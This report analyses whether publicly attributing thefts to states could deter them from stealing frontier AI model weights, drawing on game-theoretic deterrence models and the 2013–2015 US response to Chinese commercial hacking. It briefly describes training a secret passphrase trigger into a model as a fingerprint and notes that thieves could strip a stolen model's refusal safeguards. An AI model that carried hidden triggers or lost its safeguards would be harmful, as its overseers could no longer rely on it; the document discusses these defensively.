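# Whether Attribution Can Deter States from Stealing AI Model Weights

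## Deterrence, attribution and stolen model weights

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of billions of weights and an architecture, which is a short description of how to combine them. Anyone who has both can run the model on their own computers. The companies with the most capable models, most of them American, keep the weights secret and sell access to the model.

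A state that stole a model's weights would have the model without the cost of developing it. Companies can discourage theft by making it difficult. Governments can also try attribution, which means establishing who carried out an intrusion and which state, if any, was behind it. A state might decide not to steal weights if it expects others to identify and punish it. Governments have used attribution to try to deter other kinds of hacking for more than a decade, with results that are hard to interpret, but nobody has yet tried it against the theft of weights.

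### What a thief gets

A model's weights are the product of training, which takes enormous computing power, vast amounts of data and considerable engineering skill. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

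According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. RAND estimated the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A company is unlikely to keep the architecture secret for long, because many of its engineers need to know it, it is small enough to memorize, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier AI, describes the weights as effectively a single computer file, and possessing that file as equivalent to having trained the model.

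Stolen weights are more useful for running the model than for building the next one, because the thief doesn't get the training data, the code or the people who know how to do it. The value of a stolen model therefore depends partly on how far behind the thief was. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* cites estimates that Chinese AI lagged by seven to ten months. With a gap of that size, one theft would save the thief less than a year, though a thief who kept access could steal the next model too.

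If a state stole a model's weights, domestic companies could sell the model or build products on it, and the armed forces and intelligence services could run it for their own purposes. According to The Cipher Brief, the main danger is the theft of models that companies use internally and have not released, because these are more advanced than anything on the market. Bengio and colleagues note that a thief could remove the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests, and that attackers can study openly published weights to find weaknesses in similar closed models. A stolen copy of the closed model would presumably be more useful for finding them.

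Much of what American officials called theft of AI models in 2026 was actually distillation, which means training one model (the "student") on the outputs of another (the "teacher"). Distillation is a standard and often legitimate technique, but the complaint is about companies that use it on a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with its Claude model through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Lawfare reports.

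A distiller imitates a model by querying it as a customer, so the developer has a record of every question and can look for patterns. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in April that the copies do not have the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. A weight thief takes the original model, and has to break into the developer's network or recruit an insider to get it. Customer records do not help in that case, but the size of the file may. Frontier models run to terabytes, and RAND argues that this makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent.

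A developer that does not notice its weights being copied may still recognise the copy by its fingerprint, a natural or planted trait that survives in a copied or altered model. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, a set of notes on the forum LessWrong, suggests training the model to react to a secret passphrase. The developer can later type the passphrase into a suspect model that somebody has published or put on sale. A match is evidence that one model descends from the other, but it does not show who took the weights. The developer also cannot run the test on a model that never leaves a closed government network.

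### Denial and punishment

Deterrence succeeds when a would-be attacker concludes that it is likely to lose more than it gains by attacking. Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, follows the usual division into deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. In deterrence by denial, the attacker expects to fail because the defences are too good. In deterrence by punishment, the attacker expects to succeed but also expects the victim's retaliation to outweigh the gains.

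For weights, denial includes restricting who can read the file and isolating the machines that hold it. Punishment could mean indictments, sanctions, trade restrictions or some form of counter-attack. Only punishment needs attribution, since security measures can stop attackers without identifying them. The case for relying on punishment is that those measures may not be good enough. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers, most of which are states.

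Blagden thinks people worry too much about attribution. His argument is about coercion, by which he means harming someone to change their behaviour. An attacker who wants to coerce has to reveal what it wants, so the victim can harm those interests without knowing exactly who the attacker was. In his example, if an unidentified NATO member attacked Russia, Russia could retaliate against something all NATO members value.

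Inferring the culprit from its demands or interests works poorly for stolen weights. A thief who copies a file demands nothing, and wanting a frontier model is too common a motive to identify the thief. Blagden partly allows for this by listing covert espionage and theft for financial gain among the hostile acts that do not work through threats. He counts espionage as coercive only if the spy later uses the information to coerce. The victim of a weight theft therefore does need to identify the thief.

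Identifying the attacker may not be enough to deter an attack. Blagden mentions the attacks on American banks and the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, the Sands casino company in 2013 and Sony Pictures in 2014. Investigators identified the culprits as Iran and North Korea, both much weaker than the United States, yet American power had not deterred either of them. He replies that these attacks did fairly little damage, that a victim's resolve to punish grows with the harm, and that deterred attacks never show up in the record. This is reasonable for attacks on power grids, but it is harder to say whether the theft of weights belongs with the minor attacks or the serious ones. The theft breaks nothing and the victim still has its model, but the loss could be worth more than everything the Sony hackers destroyed.

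### Who did it, and who knows

Attribution has three levels, each harder than the one before: identifying the machine an intrusion came from, the person or group who operated it, and the state responsible. Even the machine can be difficult to find, because attackers route their traffic through other people's computers. Blagden notes that finding it does not prove who was using it or on whose orders.

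The case of Linwei Ding shows that identifying a thief can be much easier than linking the theft to a state. Ding, a former Google engineer, stole thousands of pages of confidential information about the hardware and software that Google uses to train large models (trade secrets, though not weights). In January 2026, a federal court found him guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August, the judge, Vince Chhabria, upheld the theft counts but threw out the espionage counts, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors had too little evidence to prove this, even though they had identified the thief, the documents he took and two Chinese companies that stood to gain.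 The test concerns Ding's state of mind, so the ruling does not settle what the Chinese government knew or wanted.

Governments sometimes act without establishing that link. The State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network while he appeals, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

State responsibility also comes in degrees. A government may order an operation, pay for it, or know about it and do nothing. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, as distillers of American models. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said only that the Chinese government was likely aware. Knowing about an operation is much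 less than directing it, so a government that wanted to punish China for the companies' conduct would have to argue that knowing is enough.

Companies and governments may know who carried out a theft without announcing it. Companies often don't disclose the intrusion at all. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details about the design of its technology. The company told its staff and board but not the public, who learned of it from the press the following year. Governments also keep quiet, often to protect their sources. When weights are stolen, the evidence may also be split between the developer, which has the network logs, and the government, which has classified intelligence that, as Bengio and colleagues note, developers cannot see.

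Public attribution means openly naming the party held responsible, whether in a statement, a technical advisory, an indictment or a sanction. A government can punish another without it, by confronting and retaliating in private, and the culprit will still understand why. Publicity is meant for allies whom the accuser wants to join in sanctions, companies that do business with the accused, and voters. Whether it adds to deterrence depends on how much those audiences can do and whether they already knew who was responsible.

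### Two kinds of espionage

Most states spy, and they accept being spied on as normal. They expel diplomats and prosecute agents, but they seldom claim that the other side was wrong to spy. The United States takes this view of espionage against governments, but it objects to commercial cyber-espionage, in which a state hacks companies for business secrets and passes them to its own companies.

President Obama wrote the distinction into American rules in January 2014, in Presidential Policy Directive 28. The directive forbids American agencies to collect foreign companies' commercial information to give American companies a competitive advantage, but permits them to collect the same information to protect the national security of the United States or its allies. President Biden's Executive Order 14086 of 2022 kept both the ban and the permission. Under these rules, whether a theft is acceptable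 depends on its purpose, and a private company can be a legitimate target. The distinction also suits the United States because its companies have so many secrets worth stealing. A government that regards its leading companies as instruments of national strength has less reason to draw the distinction, although China did accept a version of it in 2015.

Stealing model weights could be commercial espionage or ordinary intelligence work, depending on how the weights are used. If a Chinese company sold a service based on a stolen American model, that would plainly be commercial espionage, because a product worth hundreds of millions of dollars would have moved from one competitor to another. If the Chinese army ran the same model on a closed network to plan operations or find flaws in foreign software, that would look like ordinary intelligence work. Americans already raise both commercial and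 security complaints about distillation. Writers at Just Security, a forum on law and national security, object to the damage to American companies, and separately to the flow of capabilities into Chinese military and intelligence systems through "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces.

The distinction between commercial and national-security espionage complicates efforts to punish the theft of model weights. At the time of the intrusion, outsiders cannot tell which kind it is, and it may well be both, since a copied file can go to both a company and a ministry. The more an accuser stresses the military importance of the weights, the more the theft resembles something the accuser's own agencies are allowed to do. The wording of the 2014 directive, for example, would allow an American agency to copy a Chinese laboratory's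 weights to assess a military threat.

### No documented case

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. A limited search of news from 2026 found none since, although several incidents sounded like weight theft. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that in March Anthropic published 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error. The "theft" in the title refers to distillation. In April a handful of people in a private Discord chat, including a contractor for Anthropic, reportedly gained access to Mythos, a model that the company considered too dangerous to release. Fortune (2026) reports that people used the model, but not that they copied it.

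RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cited press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Neither case involved an accusation against a foreign state.

The absence of publicly known cases is only weak evidence that no state has stolen model weights. Copying leaves the original in place, a competent thief would try not to leave traces, and a victim that found some might say nothing. But without a known case, there is no direct evidence yet on whether attribution deters this kind of theft. The closest evidence is how states behaved after others accused them of different kinds of hacking, and comparing those cases is useful only if the same questions are asked of each.

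- Did other governments already presume that this state was responsible? If they did, proof told them little, and any effect must have come from something else, such as the penalty. Most governments would presume China or Russia after a theft of weights, so cases of this kind matter most.
- What evidence did the accuser publish? A bare statement asks for trust. An indictment that names officers and describes their methods gives allies and courts something to check, at some cost to the accuser's sources.
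- What did the accusation cost the accused? An official who can no longer travel to the United States has lost something, but the loss may be trivial to the state that employs him.
- What did the accused do next? A hacking group that goes quiet for a few months and returns with new tools has lost some time and little else. Even a lasting fall in intrusions may have causes at home that have nothing to do with the accusation, or may mean only that the hackers have become harder to see.

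## What formal models say about deterring an uncertain culprit

A state should hold back from stealing a model's weights when its expected gain is smaller than its expected cost:

s·G < K + a·r·C

Here G is what the weights are worth to the thief, s is the chance of getting them, K is the cost of trying, and C is the thief's loss if punished. To punish the thief, the victim has to identify it correctly, which happens with probability a, and then decide to punish it, which happens with probability r.

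Suppose a thief would gain 100 from stealing the weights and lose 400 if punished. An attempt costs nothing and always succeeds. The victim has a 70 per cent chance of identifying the thief, but punishes an identified thief only one time in ten. The expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.1 × 400, or 28, which is less than the gain of 100, so the thief is better off stealing. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

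| | Expected gain | Expected penalty | Does the thief hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 28 | No |
| Perfect attribution (a = 1) | 100 | 40 | No |
| Likelier punishment (r = 0.4) | 100 | 112 | Yes |
| Harder theft (s = 0.25) | 25 | 28 | Yes |

Perfect attribution does little to deter theft here because the victim seldom acts on it. The expected penalty cannot exceed 40 while the probability that the victim punishes an identified culprit (r) stays at 0.1. To deter theft, a victim that always knew the culprit would have to punish more than a quarter of the time. Making theft harder deters it once the probability of success (s) drops below 0.28.

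The numbers are invented, and a higher r and a lower a would favor investing in forensics. In practice, r may be the weaker term. The Stimson Center (2025), a Washington think tank, considers cyber deterrence mainly a question of political resolve, since companies can help identify attackers but only governments can impose sanctions.

The inequality also rests on several assumptions:

- The thief cares only about averages, and the probabilities are its own estimates. A victim whose excellent forensics are secret gets no deterrence from them.
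- Attribution and punishment are independent. In reality, firmer evidence might make a government readier to punish.
- The victim punishes failed attempts as readily as successful ones. If only successful thieves risk punishment, s multiplies the penalty as well as the gain. With K at zero, better security would then stop some thefts without discouraging any attempts.
- The thief keeps what it stole.

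The last assumption suits weight theft better than it suits most kinds of aggression. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026), a model of how a coalition's decision rules affect deterrence, has a similar threshold. In that model, a state attacks if the probability of retaliation is below B/(B + C), where B is its benefit from attacking and C is the punishment. That formula fits an attacker that loses its gain when punished, such as an army driven out of captured territory. With a gain of 100 and a punishment of 400, a 20 per cent chance of retaliation would deter it. A state that steals weights still has them after it is punished, so the chance has to exceed 25 per cent to deter it.

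### Hiding behind a likelier suspect

In the inequality, the thief is the only suspect. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) instead models several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and only that attacker knows how much it would gain. The defender then receives a signal representing all its evidence, such as which systems the intruder targeted, which servers it used and how it wrote its code. A "null" signal means everything looks normal. The defender then decides whom to retaliate against, if anyone.

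The signal can be wrong in three ways. The defender can miss an attack. Iran missed the Stuxnet worm for more than a year while it wrecked centrifuges, and Iranians blamed the damage on faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage. The defender can also see an attack where there was none. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to hack its voter database, but the party's Michigan branch had commissioned the attempt as a test. Or the defender can blame the wrong party. In 1998 the Pentagon blamed Iraq for a series of intrusions by three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel, and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the traffic seemed to originate.

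Retaliating against the guilty party benefits the defender, though never enough to make up for the attack, while retaliating against an innocent party leaves the defender worse off. If retaliation brings a benefit of y and a mistake subtracts 1 from it, the defender should retaliate whenever y is greater than the probability that the suspect is innocent. If y is one quarter, the defender has to be more than 75 per cent sure that the suspect is guilty.

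A potential attacker makes a similar calculation. It attacks if its gain, divided by the harm retaliation would do to it, is greater than the amount by which attacking *raises* its chance of suffering retaliation. Punishment that a state expects whether or not it attacks therefore does not deter it. If Beijing believes that Washington will keep tightening its limits on chip sales whatever China does, those limits give it no reason not to steal American model weights.

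The main result is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too. If North Korea starts attacking more often, the defender will suspect it more than before when it next detects an attack, and will suspect other potential attackers less. Those others then run a smaller risk of retaliation, so they attack more often. This happens even if they don't cooperate with North Korea or benefit directly from what it does.

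Some attackers impersonate others. American officials say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In an extension of the model that allows impersonation, the best attackers to imitate are those that are aggressive and easy to identify, because the defender readily believes evidence against them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that AI may improve attribution by sifting large amounts of evidence, but may also help attackers copy each other's style.

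Few states have both the hackers to steal frontier weights and the computers to make much use of them, so a thief has fewer other suspects to hide behind than in most cyberattacks. But one of them, China, provides very good cover. If the victim already thinks that China commits nine in ten such thefts, it passes the 75 per cent mark before examining any evidence, and a Russian or other thief can count on China taking the blame. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), a piece for policymakers by Baliga and colleagues, opens with a similar case, in which somebody steals the plans of a fighter jet and the trail seems to lead to China.

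A thief that hides behind China would have to stay hidden long after the theft, though. The formal model has one signal, which arrives soon after the attack, but stolen weights can produce another years later if the thief puts the AI model on sale and the developer recognises its fingerprint.

### When better evidence weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues show that whether better evidence strengthens deterrence depends on which kind of error it removes. Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, because each remaining alarm is more believable. Detecting attacks that used to go unnoticed also always helps if the defender can identify the attackers correctly, or if detection improves without changing how well the defender identifies them.

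A stranger result is that the defender may be better off missing an attack than detecting it without enough confidence to retaliate. Such a detection doesn't let the defender punish the attacker, and it makes similar evidence against other attackers less convincing.

Fingerprints could bring two of these improvements. A match in a commercial product might reveal a theft that nobody had noticed, and would point to the right state unless the thief had passed the weights to somebody else. A test that distinguishes copied weights from distillation would reduce false alarms.

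Detecting more attacks can backfire if the additional attacks are hard to attribute. Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the potential attackers. In the example, Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked it.

At first, Iran misses a third of each country's attacks. The Israeli attacks it detects all look Israeli, while the Saudi attacks it detects are equally likely to look Israeli or Saudi. Any attack that looks Saudi is Saudi. Israel attacks at four out of five opportunities and Saudi Arabia at one out of two. The probability that an attack that looks Israeli is Israeli is therefore 16/21, or 76 per cent, which is just enough for Iran to retaliate.

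Iran then improves its detection and catches every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. It can no longer be confident about who launched the attacks that look Saudi, so it stops retaliating for them, and Saudi Arabia starts attacking at every opportunity. Some of the extra Saudi attacks look Israeli, so Iran's confidence about those also falls below 75 per cent. Iran stops retaliating altogether, and both countries attack whenever they can.

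This could happen with weights if developers became much better at noticing that somebody had copied a file but no better at finding out who. However, the example depends on Iran being barely confident enough to begin with. Where one state is by far the most likely suspect, a few ambiguous cases would weaken deterrence less.

More certainty can backfire too. In another example, the United States gets a signal of an attack from North Korean servers. When there has been no attack, it still gets this signal a quarter of the time. North Korea would gain a third as much from attacking as it would lose from retaliation, and the United States will retaliate only if it thinks an attack is at least as likely as a false alarm. Under these conditions, North Korea attacks at a quarter of its opportunities, and the United States retaliates after two-thirds of the signals.

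American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and they can find it in a quarter of attacks. The United States always retaliates when they find it. When they don't, the server evidence looks weaker than before, because a real attack might have contained the snippet. This makes the United States more hesitant to retaliate, and North Korea responds by raising its rate of attack from a quarter to a third.

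A fingerprint could have the same effect as the snippet. If governments came to expect a match as proof of theft, they might hesitate when they had only network logs and intelligence reports, which would benefit a thief that ran the model on a closed network. But the effect depends on conclusive evidence being rare. If analysts could find the snippet in more than a third of attacks, certain retaliation in those cases would be enough by itself to deter North Korea. The absence of the evidence also has to be surprising. Nobody would expect a match from a model that outsiders can't query, so the lack of one should not count for much.

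The more serious problem with applying this model to weights is that it assumes the defender has the resolve to retaliate. Once the defender is sure enough of the culprit, it gains by retaliating, so it does. Baliga and colleagues say they set aside the older question of whether threats are credible to isolate the effects of attribution. They mention three benefits a real defender might get from retaliating: disrupting an attack that is still under way, building a reputation and satisfying a desire for revenge. Retaliation can no longer disrupt the attack once the thief has finished copying the weights.

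### When a victim should tolerate an attack

Some victims know who attacked them but do nothing. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) explains this with a "blame game" between one potential attacker and one victim. "Blame" includes both the accusation and any punishment that comes with it.

The attacker may be vulnerable or invulnerable to blame. Blaming a vulnerable attacker harms it and benefits the victim, while blaming an invulnerable one does it no harm and leaves the victim worse off. A state might be invulnerable because it hid its involvement well enough that nobody can prove its guilt, or because the victim has no suitable way to respond. The victim may or may not know which type of attacker it faces.

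A victim that does nothing also suffers a loss, mainly from public criticism. Call this loss N, and call the loss from blaming in vain F. F includes looking powerless, revealing how much the victim's investigators can see, and any retaliation by the accused. If N < F, a victim that knows its attacker is invulnerable should tolerate the attack, even when it is certain who the attacker is.

Edwards and colleagues apply this to Syria. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack, let alone accuse Israel. Syria probably knew who was responsible, but making an accusation without acting on it would have made it look weak. Japan likewise did not directly accuse China of cutting off rare earth exports to force the release of a detained fishing captain.

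A victim that doesn't know whether its attacker is vulnerable should blame the attacker if the probability of vulnerability is greater than (F − N)/(B + F), where B is the benefit of blaming a vulnerable attacker, F is the loss from blaming an invulnerable one and N is the loss from staying silent. If B is 40, F is 60 and N is 20, the threshold is 40 per cent. Public anger lowers the threshold by making silence more damaging. It can also lead a well-informed government to make an accusation that it expects to fail. Edwards and colleagues interpret the American accusation against Russia over the 2016 theft of Democratic Party emails in this way, and cite President Obama's doubts that shaming would work on Russia.

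An invulnerable attacker always attacks, whatever the victim knows. A vulnerable one holds back if it expects the victim to blame it and expects to lose more from the blame than it gains from the attack. When the victim is uncertain, the attacker has to estimate the chance that the victim knows enough to blame it. It holds back if that chance is greater than its gain from the attack divided by its loss from blame. For a gain of 100 and a loss of 400, the threshold is 25 per cent, the same as the simple inequality gives when r is 1.

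In the model by Edwards and colleagues, an attacker that is vulnerable to blame will attack if it expects the victim not to learn who did it. It will stop if it comes to believe that the victim probably knows and if the penalty is large enough. These results are more favorable to attribution than the paper's conclusion that a victim seldom benefits from improving it. They do support a narrower conclusion, that no amount of attribution deters an attacker whom blame cannot hurt.

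Whether attribution can deter weight theft depends heavily on whether the thief is vulnerable, but "vulnerable" and "invulnerable" are too crude as categories for China. It may be vulnerable to sanctions on a large company but not to the indictment of an army officer. The United States can harm China through trade and technology restrictions, but American companies would bear some of the cost and China could respond with restrictions of its own. Retaliation in kind is awkward for the United States, which calls commercial espionage illegitimate and, as Edwards and colleagues point out, may not find equally valuable industrial secrets to take.

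N may also stay low if the company and the government both keep quiet about a copied file, because the public then has nothing to be angry about. If the developer announced the theft, N would rise and some response would become more likely, but the thief would be no more vulnerable.

### Threats made in advance

In both models the victim decides how to respond only after the attack, when retaliation can no longer prevent it. Baliga and colleagues also consider a defender that can commit to its response beforehand, for instance by giving military commanders standing orders, and find that every attacker then attacks less often.

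The best commitment can involve retaliating more after strong evidence but less after ambiguous evidence. In one example, a defender that cannot commit retaliates half the time, whether its evidence is strong or ambiguous, and the attacker always attacks. A defender that can commit retaliates three-quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after ambiguous evidence. This deters the attacker whenever its potential gain is small. With fewer real attacks, a larger share of ambiguous signals are false alarms, so retaliating in response to them makes less sense.

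Baliga and colleagues therefore object to Richard Clarke and Robert Knake's proposal to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack launched from their territory. Under that rule, a thief could provoke American sanctions against China by routing the theft of model weights through a Chinese server. Baliga and colleagues also advise directing extra threats at the attackers most likely to change their behaviour, who are not necessarily the most aggressive.

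In the model, giving the defender a more destructive weapon always improves deterrence, but giving it a milder one can weaken deterrence, because a defender unsure who attacked may choose the milder weapon over the stronger one. An indictment that will probably never lead to a trial is a mild weapon. Having that option reduces the expected penalty for stealing weights if the United States would otherwise have imposed serious sanctions, and increases it slightly if the United States would otherwise have done nothing.

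A commitment deters only if the attacker believes it. *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019) adapts the model of Baliga and colleagues to a single attacker that does not know how strongly the defender can retaliate. Claiming to be strong takes no resources, and the attacker cannot check the claim. Because a weak defender would also claim to be strong, the defender cannot always tell the truth and be believed. Claims that are only partly reliable can still reduce attacks.

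In other cases the defender does better by using its claims to encourage attacks, because it then retaliates in error less often and can draw attacks when it is strong. This strategy is unattractive for protecting weights because even effective retaliation cannot recover them once they are stolen.

Welburn and colleagues study bluffs about capability, but bluffs about resolve pose much the same problem. A government that does not intend to punish a theft still has good reason to say that it will. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, recommends that the United States make credible commitments to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if a state steals model weights. The United States would keep the detailed policy largely classified and publish a shorter, deliberately less specific declaration. The vagueness leaves room for judgement when the evidence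 is poor, but a potential thief can see that it also makes the threat easier to abandon.

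## Chinese commercial hacking and the 2015 agreement

In September 2015, after the United States had indicted five Chinese army officers and threatened sanctions, China promised not to hack companies for commercial advantage. Suspected Chinese intrusions had already fallen sharply by then. The episode is the closest precedent for deterring the theft of model weights, because the hackers were copying valuable files from private companies and the American government already presumed that China was responsible. Analysts still disagree about why the hacking fell, because several possible causes occurred at about the same time.

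### From accusation to agreement

American officials blamed China long before anyone published detailed evidence. In October 2011 Mike Rogers, chair of the House Intelligence Committee, complained publicly that Chinese economic espionage had become intolerable. Keitner's *Attribution by Indictment* describes how two senior officials privately confronted their counterparts in Beijing in 2012 with proof that the Chinese army was hacking American companies.

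The public got its evidence in February 2013 from *APT1*, a report by Mandiant, an American company that investigates computer break-ins. Mandiant had traced intrusions at 141 organisations since 2006 to a single group, which it concluded was Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army. It called the group APT1, for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for capable hackers who stay in a network for a long time.

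The evidence was circumstantial but extensive. Mandiant had watched the hackers log in to their own attack servers 1,905 times, and more than 97 per cent of the time they used Shanghai internet addresses and computers set to simplified Chinese. Two of the four networks they used served the district where Unit 61398 has a 12-storey building. If the hackers were not part of the unit, the only explanation Mandiant could think of was that a secret organisation of Chinese speakers was doing the same work just outside its gates.

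APT1 stayed in a victim's network for 356 days on average. It took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organisation over ten months, so hackers were already stealing data on the scale of a frontier model's weights more than a decade ago. Mandiant published over 3,000 technical details to help other companies detect the group. The company expected the group to change its methods, and hoped only to make its work harder for a time.

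China denied the allegations. The heads of the congressional intelligence committees said the findings matched what they already knew. Within months, Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, leaked documents about American hacking, which made it harder for the United States to press its complaint.

In May 2014 the United States charged five officers of Unit 61398 with 31 counts each. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, these were the first criminal charges against known state actors for hacking. The six victims were five companies and a steelworkers' union. Prosecutors emphasized who stood to gain. They alleged that one officer stole Westinghouse's designs for pipes while the company was building four nuclear power plants in China and negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company,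 along with the emails of the executives who handled that relationship. They alleged that another took the solar manufacturer SolarWorld's cost figures and its lawyers' advice on a trade dispute. These details made the thefts commercial under the American distinction between the two kinds of espionage.

China called the charges fabricated, protested to the American ambassador and withdrew from a joint working group on cyber issues. The officers were safe from arrest as long as they stayed in China. But in June 2014 Canadian police arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, at the request of the United States for helping Chinese military hackers find files on American military aircraft. He later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 46 months in prison.

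The threat of sanctions came last. In April 2015, President Obama signed an order allowing the Treasury to freeze the assets of foreign hackers and those who sponsored them or profited from their thefts. At the end of August, the press reported that his administration was preparing to use such measures against Chinese companies. About a week before President Xi Jinping's visit in September, Obama told American business leaders he wanted China to understand that the United States was more than "mildly upset".

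On 25 September the two presidents agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage. The agreement was not legally binding and did not cover other espionage. The G20 countries later endorsed the same rule.

The United States did not formally accuse China of breaking the agreement until December 2018, when it indicted Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, two alleged members of a group called APT10. KVPR (2018) reports that they allegedly worked for a Chinese company in association with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Prosecutors said the group had hacked companies around the world over 12 years, including firms that run other businesses' computer systems and so offer a way into those businesses' networks. About a dozen allied governments issued supporting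 statements.

### How far the hacking fell

The best figures come from FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, a security company that had bought Mandiant, reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It counted 262 times that these groups remotely entered a victim's network between early 2013 and mid-2016. Of these, 182 were in the United States and the rest were in 25 other countries.

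The number of active compromises began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. It was over 60 in February 2013 and a handful in April 2016, according to the newspaper report *Chinese hacking activity down sharply* (2016).

The monthly figures must include ongoing intrusions that began earlier, because 60 new ones a month would have passed the total of 262 within five months. This makes the start of the decline hard to date. If hackers stay for months, the number of active intrusions keeps falling for some time after new ones become less frequent. It also falls if victims get quicker at finding and removing the hackers.

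The last months of FireEye's count are the least reliable because it was published in June 2016, before some victims of recent intrusions would have noticed them. If the hackers were still staying in networks for nearly a year, as APT1 had, a later count would probably have found more intrusions in early 2016. The decline in 2014 is harder to explain this way, because those victims had had well over a year to discover the intrusions.

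FireEye counted only the intrusions that its own investigations and products detected, and its customers may not have been typical. It also counted commercial espionage and spying on governments together, so its total does not show whether China kept a promise about commercial theft. Some thefts could have served either commercial or government purposes. FireEye gives the example of navigation technology, and a theft of model weights could also serve either purpose.

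Hacking of companies continued after the agreement. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 of the groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. From August 2015, the month before the agreement, to March 2016, one group collected navigation data inside an American technology company. In the spring of 2016, three groups broke into four firms that make semiconductors or the chemicals used in them, but FireEye did not see the groups take any data.

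Chinese commercial hacking showed clear signs of a resurgence by 2018. FireEye's *Suspected Chinese Cyber Espionage Group (TEMP.Periscope) Targeting U.S. Engineering and Maritime Industries* (2018) describes a sharp increase in one group's activity since the summer of 2017. According to Defense One (2018), William Evanina, the head of American counterintelligence, said in July 2018 that the agreement had produced a "lull" but had not stopped the theft. Experts told Geller, a Politico reporter, that the hacking had returned to its previous pace. Their claim is hard to check, because one group's activity is weak evidence of the total and investigators may have become better at detecting intrusions.

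### Competing explanations

The indictments fit the timing well, since the decline FireEye recorded began within weeks of them. In November 2015 current and former American officials told the Washington Post, in a report that Lawfare quotes, that the Chinese army had scaled back its commercial hacking after the charges and had not substantially resumed it. These officials may have wanted to show that the policy worked. According to the Post's headline, which Keitner cites, China had also shifted commercial hacking from the military to a civilian agency. If so, the army cut back partly because that agency had taken over the work.

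Other evidence casts doubt on the indictments' effect. Su Bin was arrested only a month later, so the timing cannot separate the effect of the arrest from that of the indictments. John Carlin, who oversaw the early prosecutions at the Justice Department, later wrote that the arrest had a large impact on Chinese thinking. In June 2015, a year after the charges, FireEye itself told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2015) that attackers faced very little risk and relatively few consequences.

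Mandiant's report provides a rough test of the effect of publishing evidence without punishment. FireEye's count begins in the month Mandiant published the report, so there are no earlier figures for comparison. But the sustained decline did not begin until mid-2014, more than a year after the evidence became public. American officials had already told officials in Beijing in person that Washington blamed them.

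The main change in 2014 and 2015 was that punishment became more likely. In the earlier inequality, r rose while a hardly changed. The proof may still have helped indirectly, since FireEye thinks that exposing the hackers probably gave the American government the public support it needed to confront China.

The threat of sanctions came too late to have started the decline, but could have deepened it. According to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*, the most dramatic drop came in the summer of 2015, shortly before the agreement. FireEye suggests that Beijing may have cut back to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit. If that were the only reason, the hacking should have rebounded after he went home. The low count in April 2016 suggests that it did not, though intrusions from around then were the most likely to be still undiscovered.

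Later events also fit the sanctions explanation. The United States never imposed the sanctions it had threatened, and by 2017 China may have decided that it never would. But relations between the two countries were also getting worse, which would have given China less reason to keep its promise anyway.

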